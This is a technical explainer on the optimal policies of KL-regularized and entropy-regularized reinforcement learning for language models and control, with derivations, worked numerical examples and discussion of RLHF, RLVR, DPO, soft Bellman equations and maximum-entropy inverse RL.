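# Optimal policies of KL-regularized and entropy-regularized reinforcement learning

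## Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text. They often add a penalty to the score that grows as the model departs from a fixed earlier version of itself. The penalty is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so this method is called KL-regularized reinforcement learning. An older method, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, adds a bonus for randomness instead. In both methods, the extra term changes which policy is optimal.

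### Language models as policies

A policy assigns a probability to every available action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. A language model is also a policy if the prompt is the situation and the whole response is the action. We write x for the prompt, y for the response and π(y|x) for the probability that policy π assigns to that response.

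A language model never computes this probability in one go. It works through tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token given all the text so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of these steps:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

If a model gives the first token probability 0.8, the second 0.5 and the end-of-output token 0.9, the output has probability 0.36. Long outputs have tiny probabilities, even under the model that generated them: a hundred tokens at 0.5 each give less than one in 10³⁰. It is therefore usually more useful to work with the ratio of the probabilities that two models give to the same output, or with the logarithm of that ratio, which is a sum over tokens.

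A reward r(x, y) is a single number for an output y to a prompt x. The expected reward of a policy is Σ π(y|x) r(x, y), the average reward over all possible outputs, weighted by their probabilities. If a model answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, its expected reward on that question is 0.3. Training averages the expected reward over many prompts.

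In classical reinforcement learning, each action changes the situation in which the next one is taken, and rewards may arrive at every step. The usual setup for language models is simpler. As Lambert explains, the prompt comes from a dataset, the model produces one response, and one reward covers the whole response. This setup suits a single answer to a single question better than it suits long conversations or the use of tools whose results the model cannot predict.

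### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), measures how spread out a policy is. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A policy that always produces the same output has entropy 0, a policy that splits evenly between two outputs has entropy 0.69, and a policy that splits 90/10 between them has entropy 0.33.

KL divergence compares two distributions:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

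The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over outputs sampled from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, since swapping p and q changes its value. For a policy π and a target distribution, KL(π‖target) is called the reverse KL and KL(target‖π) the forward KL. The two behave differently, as a case with two possible outputs, A and B, shows.

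| Policy (A / B) | Target (A / B) | Reverse KL(π‖target) | Forward KL(target‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 / 10 | 50 / 50 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 100 / 0 | 50 / 50 | 0.69 | infinite |
| 90 / 10 | 100 / 0 | infinite | 0.11 |

The last two rows matter most. When the policy drops an output that the target includes, the reverse KL stays modest but the forward KL becomes very large. When the policy produces an output that the target excludes, the opposite happens. Real language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so neither divergence becomes infinite, but the asymmetry remains.

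The penalty in language-model training is the reverse KL from the policy to the earlier model. It therefore penalizes the policy most for producing outputs that the earlier model would almost never have produced, and comparatively little for no longer producing outputs that the earlier model did. The reverse KL is also practical to estimate because it is an average over the policy's own samples, which training generates anyway. The estimate requires only the log-probability of each sampled output under both models and a subtraction. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of example texts, minimizes the forward KL from the distribution of those texts.

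### How RLHF and RLVR train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exists because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. The standard recipe, which Lambert traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022, has three steps. First, developers fine-tune a text-predicting model on examples of instructions and good responses, about ten thousand of them in the early recipes. Next, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each response a score, and the predicted chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ depends on the gap between the two scores:

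P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

A gap of 2 between the scores of two responses corresponds to an 88 percent chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred. Only gaps matter, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these chances. In the third step, the language model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model towards the responses that scored well.

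This third step introduces the reference policy π_ref, usually a frozen copy of the model produced by the first step. For each sampled response, the training code computes log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), multiplies it by a coefficient and subtracts the result from the reward. Lambert gives the usual reason for this penalty, which is that the reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy that drifts far enough from π_ref can keep gaining reward while its answers get worse.

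*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented family of models, introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) under that name. It kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that checks the output, for instance by comparing a final answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem. Such a function can also run a program against a set of tests. The reward is usually 1 or 0.

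In RLVR, the KL penalty is more of an option. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), a study of models trained this way, writes the objective as expected reward alone, then adds the KL term as a common extra. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 course lecture on regularization, that reasoning models often dropped the term and that recent recipes from the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also omit it. An analysis of the penalized objective therefore applies directly to some current training and only indirectly to the rest.

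With the penalty in place, the KL-regularized objective for a prompt x is

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

where the expectation E runs over outputs sampled from π, and training maximizes the average of J over prompts. The number β is the KL coefficient. A large β holds the policy close to the reference policy and a small β leaves it freer to pursue reward. Some authors write λ for the same quantity, or put its inverse in front of the reward; throughout, β is the weight on the penalty.

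The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a β of 0.05, a value that Lambert cites from one open training codebase, going from certain failure to certain success offsets the penalty for up to 20 nats. If the rewards were ten times smaller, the same improvement would offset the penalty for only up to 2 nats, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward.

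### The optimum of reward alone

When β is zero, the objective is just the expected reward, which is an average of the outputs' rewards weighted by their probabilities. This average reaches its maximum only when all the probability is on outputs with the highest reward. If a single output y* has the highest reward, the optimal policy therefore always produces y* and has zero entropy, even if another output's reward is almost as high. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, any policy that divides all its probability among them is optimal.

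Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from the problems of poor exploration and a wrong reward. The optimum would be the same if training sampled every possible text. They also argue that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a language model that generated only the single best text.

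That last step is open to dispute. Someone who asks for the answer to an arithmetic problem wants only the best answer, and if variety has value, it could be built into the reward. Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for caring only about the best output in tasks such as translation. They reply that a full distribution also carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that a language model's most probable output is often poor. Whether collapse is a defect depends on what the model is for, since it is a defect in a system meant to represent a range of plausible texts but much less obviously one in a system meant to choose an action.

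Training on reward alone can make a language model's output repetitive. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) reports an early example with GPT-2, a small language model by later standards. In one task, the reward was 1 if a text contained the word "Paris" and 0 if it did not. Roughly one in two thousand of GPT-2's samples before this training contained the word. After training with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes rewarded samples more probable, the model would write a word or two and then repeat "Paris" until the text ended. One output was "Siemens" followed only by repetitions of "Paris". The repetition did not increase the reward, since a single "Paris" was enough for the full reward.

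Maximizing the reward did not require this repetition. Countless fluent sentences mention Paris and have reward 1, so a policy that spread its probability over them would have scored just as well. But the reward does not depend on fluency, so a policy that babbles scores equally well. The repetition probably came from the algorithm, which reinforces every token of a rewarded text, including the superfluous ones.

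A second run in the same paper is the better example of collapse in the strict sense. The reward for a text containing "Paris" was the probability that GPT-2 assigned to that text, so one text had to score highest. The trained model converged on a news item about President Trump withdrawing from the Paris climate accord, and one version of it appeared 3,770 times among the samples. In a parallel task that targeted "very positive" text, all 10,000 samples were the same sentence.

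Khalifa and colleagues also trained a model on the original 0-or-1 reward minus a KL penalty. Its sampled "Paris" texts were all different, all contained the word, and read more or less like news copy. But in 5 of the paper's 17 tasks, the penalized runs also lost most of their variety. On the "very positive" task, two sentences made up almost 80 percent of the output. Concentrating probability on one of many equally rewarded sentences increases the divergence without increasing the reward, so the penalized objective can't have caused this loss. The training procedure had failed to find the objective's optimum. Present-day models also lose variety in training, for reasons beyond those in this small example.

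### A different optimum

An example with two outputs shows that the penalty moves the optimum. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B half the time each, A has reward 1, B has reward 0, and β is 1. A policy that stays at 50/50 has expected reward 0.5 and no penalty, so its objective is 0.5. At 90/10 the objective is 0.9 − 0.37 = 0.53. A policy that always produces A has expected reward 1 and a penalty of 0.69, so its objective is 0.31, which is lower than at 50/50. The best policy produces A about 73 percent of the time and has an objective of 0.62. It still produces B more than a quarter of the time, even though B has no reward, because eliminating B would increase the penalty more than the expected reward.

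A policy is a reward maximizer if its behaviour attains the highest expected reward available. The term describes only behaviour, not what the system wants. Even perfect training on the penalized objective need not produce a reward maximizer, although reinforcement learning trains policies to increase reward. The policy that produces A 73 percent of the time is an example. What, then, should we expect of the models that developers train on this objective?

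## The optimal policy under a KL penalty

The penalized objective has an exact optimum. For each prompt, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of every output by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

This distribution is the tilted policy. Its normalizing constant, Z(x), is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference policy's outputs. In the earlier example with two equally likely outputs, rewards of 1 and 0, and a β of 1, Z is (2.72 + 1)/2 = 1.86. Output A therefore has probability 0.5 × 2.72/1.86, the 73 percent given earlier. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as a Bayesian update with the reference policy as the prior.

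### Deriving the optimum

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the result by rewriting the objective until its maximum is obvious. With the prompt fixed and x left out of the notation, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The reward r(y) is the same number as β log exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

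The expression in square brackets is the tilted policy before rescaling, so it equals Z·π*(y):

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [Z·π*(y)] )

Z is the same for every output, and the probabilities π(y) sum to 1, so log Z comes out of the sum:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

Only the last term depends on the policy. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. This follows from log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1, by setting t = π*(y)/π(y) and averaging over π. The tilted policy therefore scores β log Z and every other policy scores less, so an optimal policy exists and is unique.

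Any policy π scores exactly β KL(π‖π*) below the optimum, the tilted policy π*. Ranking policies by the objective is therefore the same as ranking them by their reverse KL to π*. Dymetman points out that this holds within any subset of policies, so it still applies when a network can't represent π*. KL(π‖π*) is easy to confuse with the KL in the penalty, which measures how far a policy has moved from the reference policy.

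*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) uses a version of the identity for tasks with many successive actions, where the shortfall is β times the sum of the divergences at each situation the policy reaches, with later ones discounted. Because a KL divergence is flat around its minimum, small errors in the policy barely lower the objective. In the two-output example, producing A 75 percent of the time instead of 73 lowers it by only about 0.001. Liu shows that this flatness reduces the amount of data needed to learn a good policy. Once the tolerated shortfall is smaller than β, halving it roughly doubles the number of samples needed, whereas without the penalty it would quadruple the number. Because of the flatness, two training runs can also reach nearly the same score with noticeably different policies.

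A second derivation uses calculus. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, sets the derivative of the objective to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to 1. The condition that results is that

r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

must have the same value for every output. This is the penalized reward that the training code computes for each sample. If it were higher for one output than for another, moving a little probability from the second to the first would improve the objective. At the optimum there is nothing left to gain from such moves, and every output's penalized reward equals β log Z.

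### When the formula holds

The derivation needs β to be positive. At β = 0 the expression r/β has no meaning.

Z must also be finite. An upper limit on the reward guarantees this, and so does a limit on output length, since a finite vocabulary then allows only finitely many outputs. Without either limit, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose that the reference policy stops after each token with probability one half, and that the reward is the number of tokens. A policy that always writes n tokens, and otherwise follows the reference policy, has reward n and a divergence of about 0.69n. With β at 1, its objective is about 0.31n, which grows without bound, so no policy is optimal. With β at 2, the penalty outweighs the reward, Z is finite and the formula holds. Training runs for language models cap output length, so this failure is mostly theoretical.

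The last condition is that the policy can be any distribution. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states this condition in its derivation. It allows the argument to treat each prompt separately, with its own Z. A real network uses one set of weights for all prompts, so improving its answers to one prompt can change its answers to another. Fan adds that common training algorithms optimize approximations of the objective. The formula therefore describes the optimum of the objective, which is not necessarily the policy that training produces.

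### A worked example

Take four possible outputs, with the reference probabilities and rewards below, and set β to 1.

| Output | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.09 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.29 |
| D | 0.01 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.201 | 0.09 |

The products sum to Z = 2.28, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. Expected reward rises from 0.51 under the reference policy to 1.20 under the tilted policy. The tilted policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.38 nats, so its objective is 1.20 − 0.38 = 0.82, which equals log Z, as the identity requires.

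Other policies have lower objective values. The reference policy has zero divergence, but its objective is 0.51. A policy that produces all four outputs equally often has an expected reward of 1.5 and a divergence of 0.80 nats, so its objective is 0.70. A policy that always produces D has the highest possible reward, 3, but its divergence is log 100, or 4.61 nats, so its objective is −1.61.

The best output, D, becomes almost nine times as probable, by far the largest relative increase, but it remains the least likely because it started at 1 percent. The most probable output changes from A to B, a mediocre answer that the reference policy already produced fairly often.

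An output gains probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z, which is 0.82 here. That threshold is higher than the reference policy's average reward of 0.51, because exponentiation gives extra weight to high rewards. A rare fifth output with a reward of 0.7 would become less likely, even though its reward is above that average.

These results depend on the direction of the KL divergence in the penalty. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also analyzes a penalty on the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). The optimum is then β π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the same four outputs and β, this gives roughly 0.20, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.56. D rises from 1 percent to 56 percent because the forward KL barely penalizes a policy for overproducing outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. GX-Chen, Prakash and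 colleagues (2025) make the general point in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the direction of the penalty determines which family of distributions is optimal. The exponential formula gives the optimum under the reverse KL, the usual choice in language-model training.

### Which outputs gain and which lose

The tilted policy gives zero probability to any output that has zero probability under the reference policy, however large its reward, and positive probability to every other output. That positive probability can be negligible. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference policy, their rewards differ by 1 and β is 0.05, the worse one ends up with a probability of about two in a billion. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) therefore goes too far when it concludes, from the fact that these probabilities stay positive,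 that the penalty prevents a policy from collapsing onto a few outputs.

The first fact excludes very little for language models, which rule out no output entirely. What matters in practice is how much reward it takes to make a rare output common. The answer comes from dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another, which cancels Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β )

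In the four-output example, the reference policy produces D one-sixtieth as often as A. The reward gap of 3 multiplies that ratio by 20, so the tilted policy produces D about a third as often as A. The two would be equally likely if the gap were log 60, or 4.1.

This ratio doesn't depend on any other output. If C's reward rose from 2 to 10, C would take nearly all the probability, but the ratio between A and B would stay the same. The ratio is also much easier to calculate than either probability, because each probability depends on Z, a sum over every possible output that nobody can compute for a language model.

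When two outputs have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference policy. If the reward measures only whether an answer is correct, the tilted policy's correct answers have the same mix of styles, lengths, and faults that don't affect the reward as the reference policy's correct answers. In this sense, KL-regularized training preserves the base policy while tilting it, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) puts it.

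Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, because it multiplies each product and Z by the same factor, which cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the constant can differ between prompts. This is convenient for RLHF because human comparisons don't determine the constant.

The size of the gaps between rewards does affect the tilted policy. Raising D's reward from 3 to 30 would not change a policy that maximizes reward alone, because that policy depends only on which output is best. The tilted policy, which produces D 9 percent of the time, would then produce it almost always. A reward used with a KL penalty therefore needs the right differences between outputs as well as the right order.

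### Recovering the reward from the policy

The formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term is constant for each prompt. In the example, the log-ratio is 2.18 for D and −0.82 for A, and their difference is the reward gap of 3. Anyone who knows both policies and β can recover every reward gap this way without seeing the reward function.

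Rafailov and colleagues built a training method on this step in 2023, direct preference optimization (DPO). It starts from the formula that RLHF uses to fit its reward model, in which the gap between two rewards gives the chance that a person prefers one response to the other. DPO replaces each reward in that formula with its expression in terms of the policy. The two copies of β log Z(x) cancel, which removes the one quantity that nobody can compute. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, what remains is the loss

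−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Minimizing this loss trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. If people's choices follow the assumed curve, the comparisons are plentiful and cover all outputs, and the policy is unrestricted, the result is the same tilted policy that RLHF would ideally reach.

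In practice the two methods gave different results. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, then the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In a test on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of divergence from the reference policy, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. A run that had fully optimized the objective could not have been beaten at its own level of divergence, so PPO had evidently stopped short of the optimum. On summaries of Reddit posts, human raters preferred DPO's output to PPO's 58 percent of the time.

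### Optimal for some reward

Calling a policy optimal means little unless the reward is specified, because every policy π that gives positive probability to the same outputs as the reference policy is optimal under the KL-regularized objective for some reward. The inversion gives one such reward, β log(π/π_ref). With this reward, the products in the formula are the probabilities of π, so Z is 1 and the tilted policy is π itself.

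For example, the policy that produces the four outputs equally often is optimal for rewards of −0.88, −0.18, 1.02 and 3.22. A model that answers well when the prompt has an even number of words and badly when it has an odd number is also optimal, for a reward that favours exactly this pattern. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this generality by treating the log-ratios of a model still in training as its implicit rewards. It adjusts them until each program tends to rank above programs that pass only some of the tests it passes.

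Almost any trained model is therefore optimal for some reward. Calling a model optimal is informative only if we specify the reward independently of the policy, for instance as the reward that developers used in training, or limit how complicated the reward may be.

Some reward always makes a given policy optimal, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for a fixed reference policy and β, this reward is unique up to a constant for each prompt. Without the penalty, the reward isn't guaranteed to be unique, because a constant reward, such as zero for everything, makes every policy optimal. With the penalty, such a reward makes only the reference policy optimal.

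This uniqueness is useful in inverse reinforcement learning, where the goal is to infer a reward from observed behaviour. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) start from the tilted policy and look for the reward that makes expert answers most probable under it. The resulting rule raises the reward of expert answers and lowers the reward of the model's own answers, and the two adjustments cancel once the model's answers have the same distribution as the experts'. The inferred reward depends on the chosen reference policy and β, so the same expert answers would imply a different reward under another reference policy.

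### Origins of the formula

The mathematics is much older than language models. *Optimal learning with Bernstein Online Aggregation* (2014) credits Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan with proving the general result in 1975. For any function g with a finite exponential average under π_ref,

log E_ref[ exp(g) ] = max over π of { E_π[g] − KL(π‖π_ref) }

Setting g to r/β and multiplying both sides by β shows that the best achievable value of J is β log Z. Statisticians use the same formula to choose among predictors. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) minimizes expected error plus a weighted KL divergence from a prior distribution over predictors, and the solution is again the prior times an exponential.

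Also in 1975, Imre Csiszár studied the I-projection, which is the member of a set of distributions with the smallest KL divergence from a fixed distribution. The tilted policy is the I-projection of the reference policy onto the set of policies with the same expected reward as the tilted policy. In the four-output example, no other policy with an expected reward of 1.20 has a divergence as low as 0.38, since such a policy would match or beat the optimum of the objective.

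Dymetman traces the objective to the control theory of Hilbert Kappen (2005) and Emanuel Todorov (2007). They studied systems that move on their own, such as a drifting vehicle, and that a controller can steer by incurring a penalty. When the penalty has the right form, which in Todorov's work is a KL divergence from the uncontrolled motion, exponentiating the value of each state turns a hard nonlinear equation into a linear one. Natasha Jaques and colleagues applied the idea to generative sequence models in 2017, calling it KL-control, and Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models trained on human preferences in 2019.

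## Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning has no reference policy. In place of the KL penalty, it adds a bonus for the policy's own entropy, weighted by a coefficient α. For a single choice among outputs, the objective is

J(π) = E[ r(y) ] + α H(π)

This is the KL-regularized objective with a uniform reference policy, which gives each of N outputs probability 1/N. The divergence of π from that policy is log N − H(π), so the two objectives differ only by the constant α log N, which doesn't affect which policy is best. By the same derivation as before, the optimum is the tilted policy without the reference probabilities:

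π*(y) = exp( r(y)/α ) / Σ exp( r(y′)/α )

In the earlier example with four outputs, an entropy bonus with α = 1 gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 3, 9, 24 and 64 percent. These probabilities depend only on the rewards. The KL penalty gave D only 9 percent because the reference policy rarely produced it.

The conversion also works in the other direction. Levine (2018) points out in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* that a non-uniform prior over actions can become part of the reward. Adding β log π_ref(y) to the reward of every output and setting α to β turns the entropy objective into the KL-regularized one. The two frameworks are therefore mathematically interchangeable, but a developer who uses only an entropy bonus leaves out of the objective what the earlier model learned about which texts are plausible.

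### Sequences of actions

Much of the work on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning concerns robots and games, where a policy takes many actions in a row. In a state s the policy chooses an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and arrives in a new state s′. The objective adds up rewards and entropy bonuses over all steps:

J(π) = E[ Σ ( r(s_t, a_t) + α H(π(·|s_t)) ) ]

The best policy follows from working backwards. The last step is a single choice, so the formula above applies, and the best achievable value is α times the logarithm of the normalizing constant. The step before it is also a single choice, once the value of the next state is added to the reward. Repeating this gives the soft Bellman equations:

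Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = α log Σ exp( Q(s, a)/α )

π*(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/α )

The sum runs over the actions available in s. V(s) is the soft value of the state, and Q(s, a) is the soft value of taking action a there. The equations assume that each action always leads to the same next state. If the next state is random, the average of V over the possible next states replaces V(s′). In long tasks, researchers usually multiply V(s′) by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

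The soft Bellman equation replaces the maximum in the ordinary, reward-only Bellman equation with a log-sum-exp. The soft value lies between the highest Q-value in the state and that value plus α log A, where A is the number of actions, and it approaches the maximum as α goes to zero. The excess over the maximum is a bonus for having several actions to choose from. With α at 1, a state with ten actions of value zero has a soft value of log 10, or about 2.3, while a state whose only action brings a reward of 2 has a soft value of 2. When the agent can move to either state, the optimal policy chooses the one with no reward 58 percent of the time.

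With a reference policy and a KL penalty at every step, the equations become

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp( Q(s, a)/β )

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β )

The soft value can no longer exceed the highest Q, because the reference probabilities sum to 1. A state with ten actions that each have a Q of 0 now has a soft value of 0, however the reference policy divides its probability among them. If the reference policy enters the two states equally often and β is 1, the optimal policy chooses the reward of 2 about 88 percent of the time.

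### Next-token probabilities

These equations apply directly to a language model that writes one response. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, describes the setup: the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token appended. Nothing is left to chance except the policy's own choices. If the only reward arrives when the response is complete, the soft value of an unfinished text is

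V(text so far) = β log E_ref[ exp( r(x, y)/β ) ]

where the average runs over the reference policy's ways of finishing the text. The optimal policy multiplies each token's reference probability by the exponential of the resulting change in soft value, divided by β. Multiplied over a whole response, these factors cancel except for the first and last soft values, which leaves the tilted policy of the previous section.

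Suppose that every output has two tokens. The first is a or b, and the second is c or d. The reward is 3 if the output ends in c and 0 otherwise, and β is 1.

| First token | Reference probability | Reference chance of c next | Soft value | Tilted probability | Tilted chance of c next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| b | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.52 | 0.32 | 0.97 |

The soft value of a is log(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20.09) = 1.07. Before the first token, the soft value is 1.35, so the probability of b becomes 0.1 × exp(2.52 − 1.35) = 0.32. The output "bc" then has probability 0.32 × 0.97 = 0.31, the same as the formula for whole outputs gives.

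Token b more than triples in probability, although it brings no reward itself, because the reference policy is more likely to produce c after b than after a. Maximizing reward alone would not favour b, since either token can be followed by c for the full reward of 3. With an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty, the optimal policy gives a and b 50 percent each. Under the KL penalty, the optimal choice of an early token depends on how likely the reference policy is to earn a high reward after it.

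*Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) trains with soft Bellman updates for single tokens and proves that this is consistent with optimizing whole actions. Exact soft values, like Z, are infeasible to compute for real models, so a trained model can at best approximate them.

### Imperfect demonstrators, exploration and robustness

Researchers adopted the entropy term for several reasons. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to infer drivers' preferences from the routes they take. Methods that assume optimal behaviour struggle with this because drivers are inconsistent, and there may be no reward function that makes their routes clearly better than the alternatives.

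Their solution was to choose the highest-entropy distribution over routes among those that match the drivers' average use of each road feature, such as miles of interstate or number of left turns. This choice adds no assumptions beyond the match. Each route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so drivers can make mistakes, but worse routes are less likely. On a road network, where each turn has a deterministic result, this is the policy that the soft Bellman equations give with α = 1.

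Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared an average of 79 percent of its distance with the driver's actual route. Predicting the fastest route achieved 72 percent, and an earlier kind of model, which weights each turn by the exponentiated value of the single best route that follows it, achieved 77 percent.

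The gain over the earlier model is small, but the two models treat overlapping routes differently. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them begin with the same road. The earlier model gives the separate route a probability of 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third, because the soft value of the shared road counts both routes that continue from it. Ziebart's 2010 thesis developed the approach further for settings where actions have uncertain results.

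In *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017), Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues used the same mathematics to help a policy explore. Their method, soft Q-learning, trains a network to satisfy the soft Bellman equation and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). The policy keeps trying alternatives, so it is less likely to settle early on mediocre behavior. In 2018 they introduced soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a separate policy network to minimize its reverse KL to the exp(Q/α) distribution. SAC did well on many standard tests of simulated robots.

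In 2021, Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine gave a third reason for using maximum-entropy reinforcement learning by proving that it solves some robust control problems, in which a policy must work despite disturbances. A policy that has learned several ways of reaching a goal can still succeed when one of them stops working.

Ziebart and colleagues wanted the optimal policy to be random because the randomness described real drivers. When someone adds entropy only to improve exploration, the randomness is a side effect and may reduce reward.

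### The cost in reward

With a finite number of actions, there is a limit to this cost. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, state that the optimal policy under the entropy bonus falls short of the highest possible expected reward by at most

α log A / (1 − γ)

Entropy is never negative, so the regularized objective of a reward-maximizing policy is at least its expected reward. The regularized optimum achieves at least the same objective value, and its total entropy bonus is at most α log A / (1 − γ). Its expected reward is therefore within α log A / (1 − γ) of the maximum.

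With four actions, γ at 0.99 and α at 0.01, the loss is at most 1.4, in a task where the total reward can reach 100. For a task of H steps without discounting, the same argument gives a bound of α H log A. At the same α, this bound is 115 for a response of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. It is uninformative if the reward for the whole response is between 0 and 1, because the loss then cannot exceed 1 anyway.

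The argument fails altogether when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. The entropy of a continuous distribution has no lower bound, so the penalty on a precise policy can be arbitrarily large. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) give a toy problem in which the entropy bonus makes a state where failure is inevitable preferable to one where success is possible.

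Every action in the problem is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other first action leads to a bad one. From the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1, and any other action earns −20. From the bad state, every action earns −1. A policy that maximizes reward goes to the good state and then chooses an action between −0.1 and 0.1.

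Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 and γ to 0.99. In the bad state, the policy can spread over the whole interval, which has length 2, so its entropy is log 2, or 0.69, and its value is −1 + 0.69 = −0.31. In the good state, it must stay within an interval of length 0.2, where its entropy is at most log 0.2, or −1.61, and its value is 1 − 1.61 = −0.61. After discounting, heading for the bad state has a soft value of −0.304 and heading for the good state −0.603. The bad state has the higher soft value because its advantage in entropy outweighs the good state's advantage in reward.

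The gap of 0.3 is small, so the exact optimum enters the bad state only about 57 percent of the time. Its expected reward is roughly −0.15 before discounting, compared with 1 for the reward maximizer. SAC did worse because its policy was a single bell-shaped curve, which can't easily cover both halves of the interval, and training centred it on the bad half. Zhang and colleagues' soft values don't support their claim that the maximum-entropy optimum itself sends almost all attempts to the bad state. PPO, which they ran without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good state.

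An informed reference policy would remove the problem. Suppose it enters both states equally often and finds the narrow range with probability q. With β at 1, the soft value of the good state is about 1 + log q and that of the bad state is −1, so the optimal policy favours the good state when q is above 13.5 percent. With a uniform reference policy, q is only 10 percent, so the optimal policy favours the bad state.

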